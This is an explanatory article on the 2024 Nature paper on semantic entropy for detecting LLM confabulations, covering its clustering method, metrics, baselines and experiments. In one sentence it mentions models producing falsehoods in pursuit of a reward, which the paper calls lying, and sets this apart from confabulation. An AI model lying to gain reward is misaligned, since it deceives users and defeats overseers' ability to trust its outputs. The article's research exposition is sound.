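# Semantic entropy for detecting confabulations: the Nature 2024 results and their reception

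## What semantic entropy measures and what counts as a confabulation

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues reported that they could detect arbitrary false answers by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning. They called these errors confabulations and the measure semantic entropy, and argued that confabulations are one of the main kinds of mistake models make.

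The method relies on randomness in how models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A number called the random seed fixes the draws, so the same question can yield a different answer with a new seed. The answers may differ only in wording or also in meaning. Semantic entropy is meant to measure differences in meaning and ignore differences in wording.

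### Wrong and arbitrary

Researchers use "hallucination" loosely, for almost any fluent output that is false or unsupported. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. A model confabulates if, given the same instructions, it sometimes answers G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. The accompanying blog post from OATML, their research group at Oxford, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describes a simple test, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

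The definition excludes wrong answers that keep the same meaning from sample to sample, whatever their cause. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time. A model may also produce a falsehood in pursuit of a reward, which the paper calls lying, with quotation marks around the verb. Some models fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what they learned to new settings. The resulting text can look exactly like a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues think the mechanisms are different and that using a single word for all of them is unhelpful.

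The paper makes two claims about confabulations, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that some wrong answers change when the seed changes, which anyone with access to the model can check. The paper also describes confabulations as hallucinations that come from a lack of knowledge in the model. Resampling alone can't establish this, because a model that names the right target of Sotorasib more often than the wrong one has presumably learned something about the drug, even though its answer changes with the seed.

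"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means a false account that a patient gives, without meaning to deceive, to fill a gap in memory. That definition is loose enough to support other technical meanings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term for something close to the opposite of the Nature paper's meaning, an error that persists through any rewording or resampling.

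### From ten answers to one number

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. The 2024 Nature version keeps the same three steps of sampling several answers, clustering them by meaning, and computing the entropy over the clusters.

For the question-answering experiments, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from a single model at temperature 1. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the likeliest tokens, and a value of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Each token was drawn from at most the 50 likeliest, and only from as many of those as it took to reach a combined probability of 0.9. The researchers also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, where the likeliest tokens are nearly always chosen. They treated this as the model's best answer and graded it as right or wrong. They then used the entropy calculated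 from the ten samples to predict that grade.

Answers are clustered by entailment. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers belong to the same meaning cluster if each entails the other. The test has to include the question because a short answer like "Paris" isn't a statement on its own, so it entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other.

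The algorithm groups answers by meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new cluster if it finds no match. Sorting ten answers takes nine comparisons if they all share one meaning and 45 if they all differ. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked it to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. They also tried DeBERTa, a far smaller model that other researchers had trained to recognise entailment. OATML estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once.

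The clustering step can split answers that should be together or merge answers that should be separate. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". These answers landed in two clusters because the year doesn't entail the full date, and the method flagged a confabulation where there was probably none. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which the entailment model missed entailments, which split one meaning across several clusters and inflated the entropy, particularly on short trivia answers. OATML describes a wrongly merged cluster for a question about what encephalitis inflames, where the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although they are different answers in that context.

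The order in which answers are processed can also affect the clusters. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, note that a model's judgments of equivalence are not guaranteed to be transitive. It may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Since the algorithm checks only a cluster's first member, a different order could then produce different clusters. These problems do not necessarily undermine the method. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to check their DeBERTa-based classifier and found it accurate 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on a reading-comprehension set. However, they tested the 2023 version, and the 2024 paper switched to full-sentence answers and a different entailment model.

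The last step turns clusters into a number. The entropy of a probability distribution is low when one outcome dominates and high when many outcomes share the probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning is the sum over all the answers that express it. Writing *x* for the question, *s* for an answer and *c* for a meaning cluster:

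$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms the result comes out in nats.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows the effect of summing the probabilities of answers that share a meaning. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the three answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, naive entropy is still 0.94 because it counts each word sequence as a separate answer. Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar described this as the difference between a model being uncertain about what to say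 and being uncertain about how to say it.

Farquhar and colleagues adjusted the formula in two ways when they computed semantic entropy. Longer answers have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together, so they used the average log-probability per token instead of the total. They concede that this has little theoretical justification, though it worked in their preliminary experiments. The averaged figures are no longer proper probabilities and could add up to more than one, so the researchers also divided each cluster's figure by the total for all clusters in the sample.

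A discrete version drops token probabilities altogether. OpenAI did not expose them for GPT-4 when the researchers ran their experiments, and without them the formula above is useless. Discrete semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each cluster instead. If $n_i$ of the $M$ samples fall in cluster $C_i$, then

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{n_i}{M}$$

and the entropy formula stays the same.

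If six of ten sampled answers to the sotorasib question mean G12C and four mean G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367, or about 0.67 nats. If the ten answers name ten different targets, each cluster has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If all ten name the same target, whether G12C or G12D, there is one cluster with a share of 1 and the entropy is zero, because ln 1 = 0.

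The maximum of 2.30 is ln 10, which is set by the number of samples. Five samples can't score above ln 5, or 1.61, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the sample count before comparing scores. Ten samples will also often miss meanings that the model produces only occasionally, so the score can be too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the discrete version does underestimate entropy on average at typical sample sizes, using the probability-based version with 100 samples as the standard. This matters less for ranking questions against each other, provided the shortfall is similar across questions, than for reading the score as an absolute quantity.

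### Arbitrary is not the same as false

Semantic entropy doesn't measure truth, so ten identical wrong answers get the best possible score. Token probabilities don't fix this in the standard version, because when the sample has only one cluster, dividing by the total gives that cluster a probability of 1 however unlikely the individual tokens were. Checking token-level confidence separately could in principle catch some of these cases, which is why *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* keeps it as a second signal. Farquhar stated the limit when the Nature paper came out: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

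Semantic entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are acceptable, a failure that gets less attention. Lin and colleagues use the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as it stood in 2023. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. A model that split five to five between them would score 0.69, slightly above the Sotorasib example, without having said anything false. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, make the same point with "What is a date?", where a model can use different senses of the word, reach maximum entropy, and still give only acceptable replies. The *Nature* paper does not distinguish uncertainty that comes from the question from uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance. That simplification is tolerable for trivia and biomedical questions with one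 expected answer, but it would be a serious problem for open-ended requests.

Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not for any particular answer. Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for a property of the whole spread of answers to an input and "confidence" for a property of one answer, so semantic entropy is a measure of uncertainty. In *Semantic Density*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) likewise criticize the score as "prompt-wise". In the six-to-four Sotorasib case, a user who received G12C and a user who received G12D would see the same warning, 0.67, though under the definition only the G12D user received a confabulation. Qiu and Miikkulainen add that equivalence is all-or-nothing, so a six-to-four split between G12C and G12D scores the same as one between G12C and some unrelated protein.

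So it is more accurate to say that semantic entropy flags questions on which a model is likely to confabulate, as the abstract of the Nature paper does. That is enough for a system deciding whether to answer at all, or whether to look something up first. It is less precise for judging a specific answer the model has already given, and Lin and colleagues argue from their own experiments that answer-level confidence works better for that.

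### Scoring the detector

Semantic entropy has no natural threshold above which a model counts as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used two measures that cover every possible threshold, AUROC and AURAC. A hypothetical set of ten questions shows how both work. The model gets six right and four wrong, and each question's discrete semantic entropy comes from ten sampled answers.

| Question | Samples per meaning cluster | Entropy (nats) | Graded answer |
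|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.00 | right |
| B | 10 | 0.00 | right |
| C | 10 | 0.00 | wrong |
| D | 9, 1 | 0.33 | right |
| E | 8, 2 | 0.50 | right |
| F | 7, 3 | 0.61 | right |
| G | 6, 4 | 0.67 | wrong |
| H | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | right |
| I | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | wrong |
| J | ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | wrong |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ten samples, many questions share a score, and ties usually get half credit, as in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026). Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. Wrong answers I and J each score higher than all six right answers, which gives 12 points. G scores higher than five of them and lower than H, which gives 5.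 C ties with A and B, for half a point each, and scores lower than the other four. The total is 18 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.75.

Question C is a repeated error, which semantic entropy is not meant to detect. Without it, the AUROC rises to 17 out of 18, or 0.94. This difference matters when reading the published figures (semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the main experiments), because Farquhar and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong and did not label which wrong answers were arbitrary.

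AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, measures the accuracy a user would get if the system refused the questions with the highest entropy. Answering all ten gives 60% accuracy. Refusing J leaves six right out of nine, or 67%, and refusing I as well raises accuracy to 75%. Refusing H removes a right answer and lowers accuracy to 71%, then refusing G raises it to its peak of 83%. Refusing F, E and D removes three more right answers, and accuracy falls to 80%, 75% and then 67%. It stays at 67% on average after that, because A, B and C are tied and one of them is wrong. The most cautious setting is therefore less accurate than a moderate one, entirely because of the repeated error. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines AURAC as the average of these accuracies, which is 0.71 for the ten values here.

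The idea behind AURAC is older than the work of Farquhar and colleagues, who introduced it as a new measure. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) credits accuracy-reject curves to 2010 work by Nadeem and colleagues, and already treats the area under them as a summary of performance.

AURAC is harder to interpret than AUROC because it reflects the quality of both the detector and the model. In the ten-question example, refusing questions at random would give 0.60 on average, which is the model's plain accuracy. A perfect detector that refused all four wrong answers first would reach only 0.89. A better model that got nine of the ten questions right would average 0.90 even with a detector that refused questions at random. AURAC comparisons therefore make sense between detectors run on the same model and questions. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) reports each model's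 plain accuracy next to its AURAC so that readers can see how much the detector added.

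## The question-answering and arithmetic experiments

The main experiments in the *Nature* paper tested six models on five sets of questions, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones. They compared it with three baseline detectors to see whether grouping answers by meaning improved detection.

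Four of the five datasets test factual knowledge. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SQuAD 1.1 tests reading comprehension with questions about Wikipedia passages. The BioASQ questions come from the 2023 edition of an annual life-sciences challenge, and NQ-Open consists of questions that people typed into Google Search. The fifth dataset, SVAMP, contains elementary-school arithmetic word problems. The researchers drew 400 test questions at random from each dataset, and another 400 for the baselines that need training.

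The experiments used six models. Three were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Two were versions of Falcon Instruct, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, with 7 and 40 billion. The sixth was Mistral Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, with 7 billion. Sampling ten answers per question from each model, for 2,000 questions, gives 120,000 answers.

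The researchers prompted the models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence. The answers averaged 96 characters, with a standard deviation of 70. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to judge which answers entailed each other because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. GPT-4 graded the model's low-temperature answer against the dataset's reference answer. In the notes to their published code, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that each run costs $5 to $30 in OpenAI fees, or $150 to $900 for all 30 combinations. The 70-billion-parameter models also need two large server GPUs.

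Farquhar and colleagues chose ten samples after an analysis in the paper's supplement, but they write in their blog post that "5 or so is plenty". *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), a paper on estimating semantic entropy, reports the same AUROC with 59% of the samples, partly by using more of them on the harder questions.

### Sentences instead of phrases

Earlier work on uncertainty in language models mostly used answers of a few words. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, a follow-up from the same Oxford group, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report average lengths of about 15 characters for short answers and 100 for sentences, and remark that the short format increasingly differs from how people use chatbots. Semantic entropy should also help most with sentences, since a sentence can be phrased in many more ways than a name.

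Longer answers are harder to grade. For short phrases, the researchers could use F1, a word-overlap score that combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 exceeded 0.5. This method fails for sentences. If the reference is "Portugal" and the model answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal", the answer is correct, but its F1 is below 0.3 because most of its words are missing from the reference. The researchers therefore needed a model to grade answers in the sentence-length experiments.

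Farquhar and colleagues also ran a short-phrase version of the experiments. The main text describes the setup, but the scores are in the supplement. All the results below are for sentence-length answers.

### Why the models did not see the passages

Some of these datasets come with passages that a reader can use to find the answer. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because, they explain, recent models get too many questions right with them, which leaves too few errors to study.

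Kossen and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. In the short-answer format, Llama 2 7B answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly without the accompanying text and 78% with it. Adding the text also lowered the model's semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50.

The drop in entropy is evidence for the *Nature* paper's claim that confabulations come from a lack of knowledge, because the model's answers became more consistent when the researchers supplied the missing information. However, the result covers only one model on one dataset, and it doesn't show that every error came from ignorance.

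Because the passages were withheld, the experiments test whether a detector can spot errors when a model answers from memory. A model that misreads a contract or medical record it has been given may fail in quite different ways, and the 30 combinations provide very little evidence about those failures.

Leaving out the passages also makes some questions vague, because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had a particular Wikipedia passage in front of them. Farquhar and colleagues used version 1.1 of SQuAD to avoid the deliberately unanswerable questions added in version 2.0, but that choice doesn't remove this vagueness. One of the paper's printed examples is a question about which "sector of construction" covers refineries, mills and manufacturing plants. The answer depends on how the construction industry is divided up, which the passage presumably explained. A model that varies its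 answer here may lack knowledge, or it may just not know which classification is meant.

### The three baselines

The simplest baseline is naive entropy. It uses the same ten samples as semantic entropy but skips the clustering, so it needs token probabilities and no graded examples. As Kossen and colleagues describe the calculation, it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens within each answer, and then averages across the answers. For $M$ answers, where answer $m$ has $N_m$ tokens:

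$$NE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{i=1}^{N_m}\ln P\left(s^{(m)}_i \mid s^{(m)}_{<i},\, x\right)$$

A made-up example shows how badly naive entropy can fail when answers are sentences. Suppose a model always answers a question with the same ten-token sentence, except for one token that names a protein, which it picks from four with equal probability. Naive entropy, averaged over the ten tokens, is (ln 4)/10, or about 0.14. Now suppose the model's answer to another question always has the same meaning, but five of its ten tokens are each chosen from two equally likely synonyms. Naive entropy is then (5 ln 2)/10, or about 0.35, so it is higher for the question with the consistent answer. Semantic entropy would be about 1.4 for the first question and zero for the second.

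The other two baselines use graded answers. Farquhar and colleagues took both ideas from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues.

In P(True), the model assesses its own answer. The model first produces the usual ten samples. The researchers then show it all ten as brainstormed ideas, followed by its most probable answer, and ask whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to "a". The prompt begins with up to 20 solved examples from the training set, each marked with whether the proposed answer was true. The researchers used fewer examples when long questions left too little room in the prompt.

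P(True) gives the model the same disagreement among samples that semantic entropy measures. Kossen and colleagues say it uses examples to teach the model that answers are more likely to be wrong when the samples differ in meaning. Comparing it with semantic entropy partly tests whether a model can use a list of answers to predict errors as reliably as a fixed formula can.

Embedding regression predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly from its hidden states, without repeated samples. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text and uses to predict the next token. The researchers took the final hidden state for each training question, recorded whether the model had answered correctly, and fitted a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to predict correctness from the hidden state. The method needs all 400 graded training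 examples and access to the model's internals, but it takes little compute to use once trained. In the 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues had instead retrained their whole language model to predict whether it would be right. Farquhar and colleagues chose the simpler version because it takes less compute and is easier for other researchers to reproduce.

Farquhar and colleagues describe embedding regression as a strong baseline, which is debatable. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and 400 examples is not many for learning which of them matter. The final layer may also be the wrong one to use. Kossen and colleagues trained similar classifiers, and found that with sentence-length answers the middle layers often worked best, plausibly because the last layers mostly carry information about the next token. The comparison is indirect because those classifiers predicted semantic entropy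 rather than correctness. Still, a better supervised detector might well have scored higher than this one.

### The scores

Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy came out well ahead.

| Method | What it uses | Graded examples it needs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples, shown back to the model | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
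| Naive entropy | Ten samples, not grouped | None | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | The final hidden state | 400 | 0.687 |

Out of 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong, semantic entropy ranks about 21 in the wrong order, compared with about 30 for the best baseline. This is a real improvement, but the method is still far from reliable enough to use alone.

Semantic entropy also had the best AURAC. Farquhar and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, though the scores count errors of every kind.

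Discrete semantic entropy, which uses no token probabilities, performed about as well as the full version, so most of semantic entropy's advantage over the naive baseline probably comes from grouping answers by meaning. Some of the advantage may also come from a change in the formula. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that after the 2023 paper they replaced a plain average of log-probabilities with a formula that gives likelier answers more weight, and that this gave "much better results" even though the two should agree on average in theory. They also fixed software bugs that had made the 2023 results look worse than they should have.

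#### How much the averages hide

Farquhar and colleagues report no standard errors for these averages. They argue that the spread of the scores depends more on the choice of models and datasets than on the method, and that it is more informative to check whether the methods keep the same ranking across datasets.

The five datasets were hand-picked, so they shouldn't be treated as a random sample of all possible questions, but the error from testing only 400 questions per dataset is easy to estimate. If half of the 400 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.02 by a standard approximation, or about 0.01 for one model averaged over five datasets. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 over the nearest baseline is too large to be this kind of noise, even allowing for overlap among the 30 results (three of the six models are LLaMA 2). The baselines are within 0.011 of each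 other, so their order in the table means very little.

Semantic entropy performed similarly across the three model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, scoring between 0.78 and 0.81. Each score has an error of about 0.01, so it would be unwise to conclude that the method works better for one family than for another.

Performance that is stable across models may still vary across datasets, but the main text reports only averages over all five and leaves the individual scores to the supplement. This matters most for SVAMP, the only arithmetic set. If semantic entropy scored 0.70 on SVAMP and averaged 0.81 on the other four, the overall mean would still be 0.79. So the average can't show that the method works as well for arithmetic as for trivia.

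There is reason to expect arithmetic to be different, because a word problem usually states the facts needed to solve it, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from faulty reasoning than from a missing fact. Suppose a problem says that Ana has 12 pencils, three more than Ben, and asks how many Ben has. A model that always adds when a problem contains the word "more" will answer 15 in all ten samples, and its semantic entropy will be zero. The paper's definition of confabulation excludes systematic reasoning failures like this one. If the model instead adds in some samples and subtracts in others, its answers will split between 15 and 9, and semantic entropy will flag the question. How well the method does on SVAMP depends on which of these happens more often. Kossen and colleagues' follow-up reused the four factual datasets but left out SVAMP, so it doesn't settle whether arithmetic is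 different.

Kossen and colleagues point out that BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because they have so few possible meanings. A model that guesses at random on a yes-no question has a semantic entropy of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. On an open question, a model that gives the same answer in seven samples out of ten and three different answers in the other three has a semantic entropy of 0.94. The random guess therefore appears more trustworthy. Mixing the two types of question in one test should make semantic entropy somewhat less accurate, although in practice a user could set a separate threshold for each type.

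#### Unfamiliar questions and larger models

Embedding regression scored 0.687 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset, and it did worse when they came from different ones. Farquhar and colleagues measured this decline by training the classifier on each of the other four datasets in turn and averaging the results. They plot the decline but don't give a number in the text. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it has no training stage.

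This was one of the paper's main arguments for an unsupervised method, and later evidence from Kossen and colleagues supports it. They compared two types of classifier that read a model's hidden states. One learned to predict whether the answer was correct, much like embedding regression, and the other learned to predict whether semantic entropy was high. On familiar datasets, their AUROC scores were within about 0.03 of each other. On datasets not seen in training, the classifiers that predicted semantic entropy scored higher for every model, by between 0.02 and 0.11.

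Kossen and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on correctness may learn facts about the dataset instead of the model's uncertainty. It might learn that the model is usually right about geography, which helps on geography questions but not on other subjects. They also suggest that correctness is harder to predict from a hidden state because it depends on the outside world as well as on the model. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

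P(True) seemed to improve as the models got larger, though semantic entropy still beat it at every size. Farquhar and colleagues thought P(True) might become more competitive for very capable, honest models in settings those models understand well, but added that these are not the cases where good uncertainty estimates matter most.

That remark has become more important by late 2026, because all six models date from 2023 and are now outdated. The journal accepted the paper by Farquhar and colleagues in April 2024 and published it in June, and they acknowledged in a blog post that there were already newer models worth trying. The six models' average of 0.790 is good evidence that grouping by meaning helped with models of that generation. It doesn't show whether the lead over P(True) holds for far more capable models, and the trend with size is a reason to think the lead might shrink.

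### The four printed examples

The paper shows four questions the researchers asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, with three sampled answers to each and the classifications from the two entropy measures.

| Question, in brief | Sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which construction sector covers refineries and mills? | "Industrial" twice, "heavy industrial" once, in varied sentences | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
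| What does the STARD10 protein do? | Three different functions | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Which country's national music is fado? | Portugal, in nearly identical sentences | Not a confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | "1998" once, "1 October 1998" twice | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues chose these to illustrate the possible combinations of verdicts, so they say nothing about how often each one occurs.

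The fado question is an easy case because the model gives almost the same answer word for word each time, so any measure of variation would be low. The STARD10 question is also easy, because the answers vary widely. According to the reference answer, STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, which means it moves fats around. The model's main answer was that it inhibits a growth-control pathway called mTOR, while the samples connect it with the cell's internal skeleton, with genetic recombination, and with the breakdown of fats in the liver. These answers are a clear example of confabulation, since they are fluent and specific but give incompatible accounts of what the protein does. One sample does at least involve fats, but a user who saw only a single answer could not tell whether to take it seriously.

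The construction question is the example that shows the advantage of semantic entropy over naive entropy. The three answers are worded quite differently, so naive entropy is high and wrongly suggests a confabulation. Clustering puts all three answers together, so semantic entropy is low, which correctly indicates that the model is consistent.

On the BSkyB question, semantic entropy gives the false alarm, because the year and the full date landed in separate clusters. Counting only the three printed samples, the clusters have shares of one third and two thirds, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. That is almost as high as the 0.67 for the six-to-four split in the Sotorasib example, where the model gave two incompatible answers. The BSkyB answers are compatible, and either would satisfy someone who wanted to know roughly when the service started.

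Farquhar and colleagues attribute the error to overly sensitive clustering and say that the right grouping depends on context. They're right, and the construction question shows that the problem isn't limited to this example. The algorithm followed its definition when it separated the year from the full date, since the year doesn't entail the full date. But "heavy industrial" likewise entails "industrial" and not the reverse, so the strict rule would have split those answers too and produced a false alarm. The method succeeded on the construction question and failed on the date question because the entailment judgment was loose in the first case and strict in the second.

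A looser rule would not clearly be better. Suppose the samples had been "1 October 1998", "12 October 1998" and "3 November 1998". The model would be making up the day each time, but a method that compared only the years would fail to detect this, as would the grading if the reference answer gave just the year. The precision required depends on the person asking, and the method has no access to that information.

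The same difficulty appears with a newer model. In *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy*, a chemist's account of rebuilding the method from scratch, Schrier (2024) asked GPT-4o ten times who makes the best pizza on Arthur Avenue in the Bronx. GPT-4o then sorted its ten answers into nine clusters, and some of the splits are hard to defend. Three answers chose Full Moon Pizzeria, but one of them, which began by saying that opinions vary, was put in a cluster by itself. Two answers that chose Zero Otto Nove were also separated. Schrier's score, converted to natural logarithms, is 2.16 nats. Merging the answers that name the same restaurant would give seven clusters and 1.83 nats. The question has no agreed answer, so the score would be high either way, but the inflation would matter more for a question whose score is near the threshold.

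*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible remedy for all-or-nothing equivalence. The method computes an entropy from a matrix of the similarities between every pair of answers (or clusters). When different clusters have zero similarity, it can reproduce ordinary semantic entropy exactly.

For two equally weighted clusters with similarity $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the matrix is

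$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & k\\ k & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$, and the method applies the usual entropy formula to them. Suppose ten answers about BSkyB split evenly between the year and the full date. If $k = 0$, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy. If the two clusters have a similarity of $k = 0.8$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.33. This makes the false alarm much weaker without requiring a decision on whether a year and a full date mean the same thing.

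Nikitin and colleagues report that their method outperformed semantic entropy across 60 combinations of model and dataset. However, it still requires choosing how to measure similarity. A measure that rates a year and a date as similar could also rate "G12C" and "G12D" as similar, because they look nearly the same, even when one is the right drug target and the other is wrong.

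## The GPT-4 biography experiment

These scores all came from single-sentence answers, but chatbots often write paragraphs that mix true and false claims. A warning about an entire paragraph does little to help a reader decide which claims to check, so Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to score individual claims and tested it on short biographies by GPT-4.

### Why resampling a paragraph fails

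Asking for the same biography ten times and comparing the versions would not reliably detect confabulations, because two paragraphs almost never entail each other. Each mentions facts that the other leaves out, so ten accurate biographies could easily land in ten clusters and get the maximum entropy of 2.30.

Regenerating one sentence at a time while keeping the preceding text has a similar problem. After a sentence about a person's birthplace, GPT-4 may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. Even if every description is correct, the entropy would be high because the model varies which fact it mentions. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the original problem with naive entropy, which counts a change of wording as a change of meaning.

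Their solution is to ask about each fact separately. A question such as "Where was she born?" fixes the topic, so any differences between the answers should concern the birthplace. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares methods that skip the questions. These methods split a response into sentences or claims and check each one against other responses to the same prompt. This is simpler, but a new biography that never mentions the birthplace provides no evidence for or against a claim about it.

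### Scoring one claim

Suppose GPT-4 writes a paragraph about Thomas Verrall, an imaginary Canadian botanist, that includes the claim "Verrall studied botany at McGill University." The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model lists every factual claim in the paragraph as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a model writes three questions that the claim might answer, given the text before it. The prompt forbids yes-no questions and tells the model not to use specific facts from the claim, so "Did Verrall study at McGill?" would break both rules. Running the prompt twice gives six questions.
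3. GPT-4 answers each question three times. The prompt includes the biography up to that point and asks for as few words as possible, because GPT-4 otherwise gave long, heavily hedged answers.
4. The program adds the original claim to the three answers, clusters all four by meaning and computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The claim's final score is the average entropy over its six questions.

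The table shows made-up answers for the Verrall claim. Each question has four items to cluster, so its entropy can range from zero to ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Question | Three new answers | Cluster sizes, including the claim | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Verrall go to university? | McGill, McGill, Toronto | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| What subject did he study? | Botany, botany, botany | 4 | 0.00 |
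| Which institution trained him? | McGill, Queen's, Toronto | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| In which city was he a student? | Montreal, Montreal, Toronto | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| What was his academic training in? | Botany, botany, botany | 4 | 0.00 |
| What did he do in his twenties? | Taught school, army service, survey work | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

The average score is 0.59. The uncertainty seems to be about where Verrall studied rather than whether the subject was botany, but a single score doesn't show which part of the claim is doubtful. The last question also covers too broad a period, and all its answers could be true together. Without that question, the average would be 0.43.

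Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim to keep the score tied to it and to help catch questions that the model has interpreted completely differently. However, entropy does not depend on which cluster the claim is in. In the first row, two of the three new answers support McGill. If all three had been "Toronto", the claim would be alone in its cluster, but the split would still be three to one and the entropy 0.56. A claim that all three new answers contradict can therefore get the same score as one that two of them support. Counting how many new answers agree with the claim would separate these cases.

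The procedure also needs many model calls. Each claim takes two calls to write questions and 18 to answer them. The biographies averaged about seven claims, so checking a biography takes roughly 140 calls, plus the entailment comparisons. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, a follow-up by Han, Band and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tries to avoid these repeated calls. It reports that classifiers reading a model's hidden states performed comparably to multi-sample methods on long text, using only one sample. Unlike the 2024 procedure, these classifiers need access to the model's internals. The older method is still available in software from CVS Health, a US healthcare company, whose guide *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)* lists it as "Long-form Semantic Entropy".

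### The biographies and the scores

Farquhar and colleagues drew 21 people at random from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They wanted people notable enough for a Wikipedia page but without much detailed coverage elsewhere, since a model is likely to get some facts about them right and others wrong. GPT-4 (version 0613) wrote a biography of each person. The biographies averaged 442 characters, with a standard deviation of 122.

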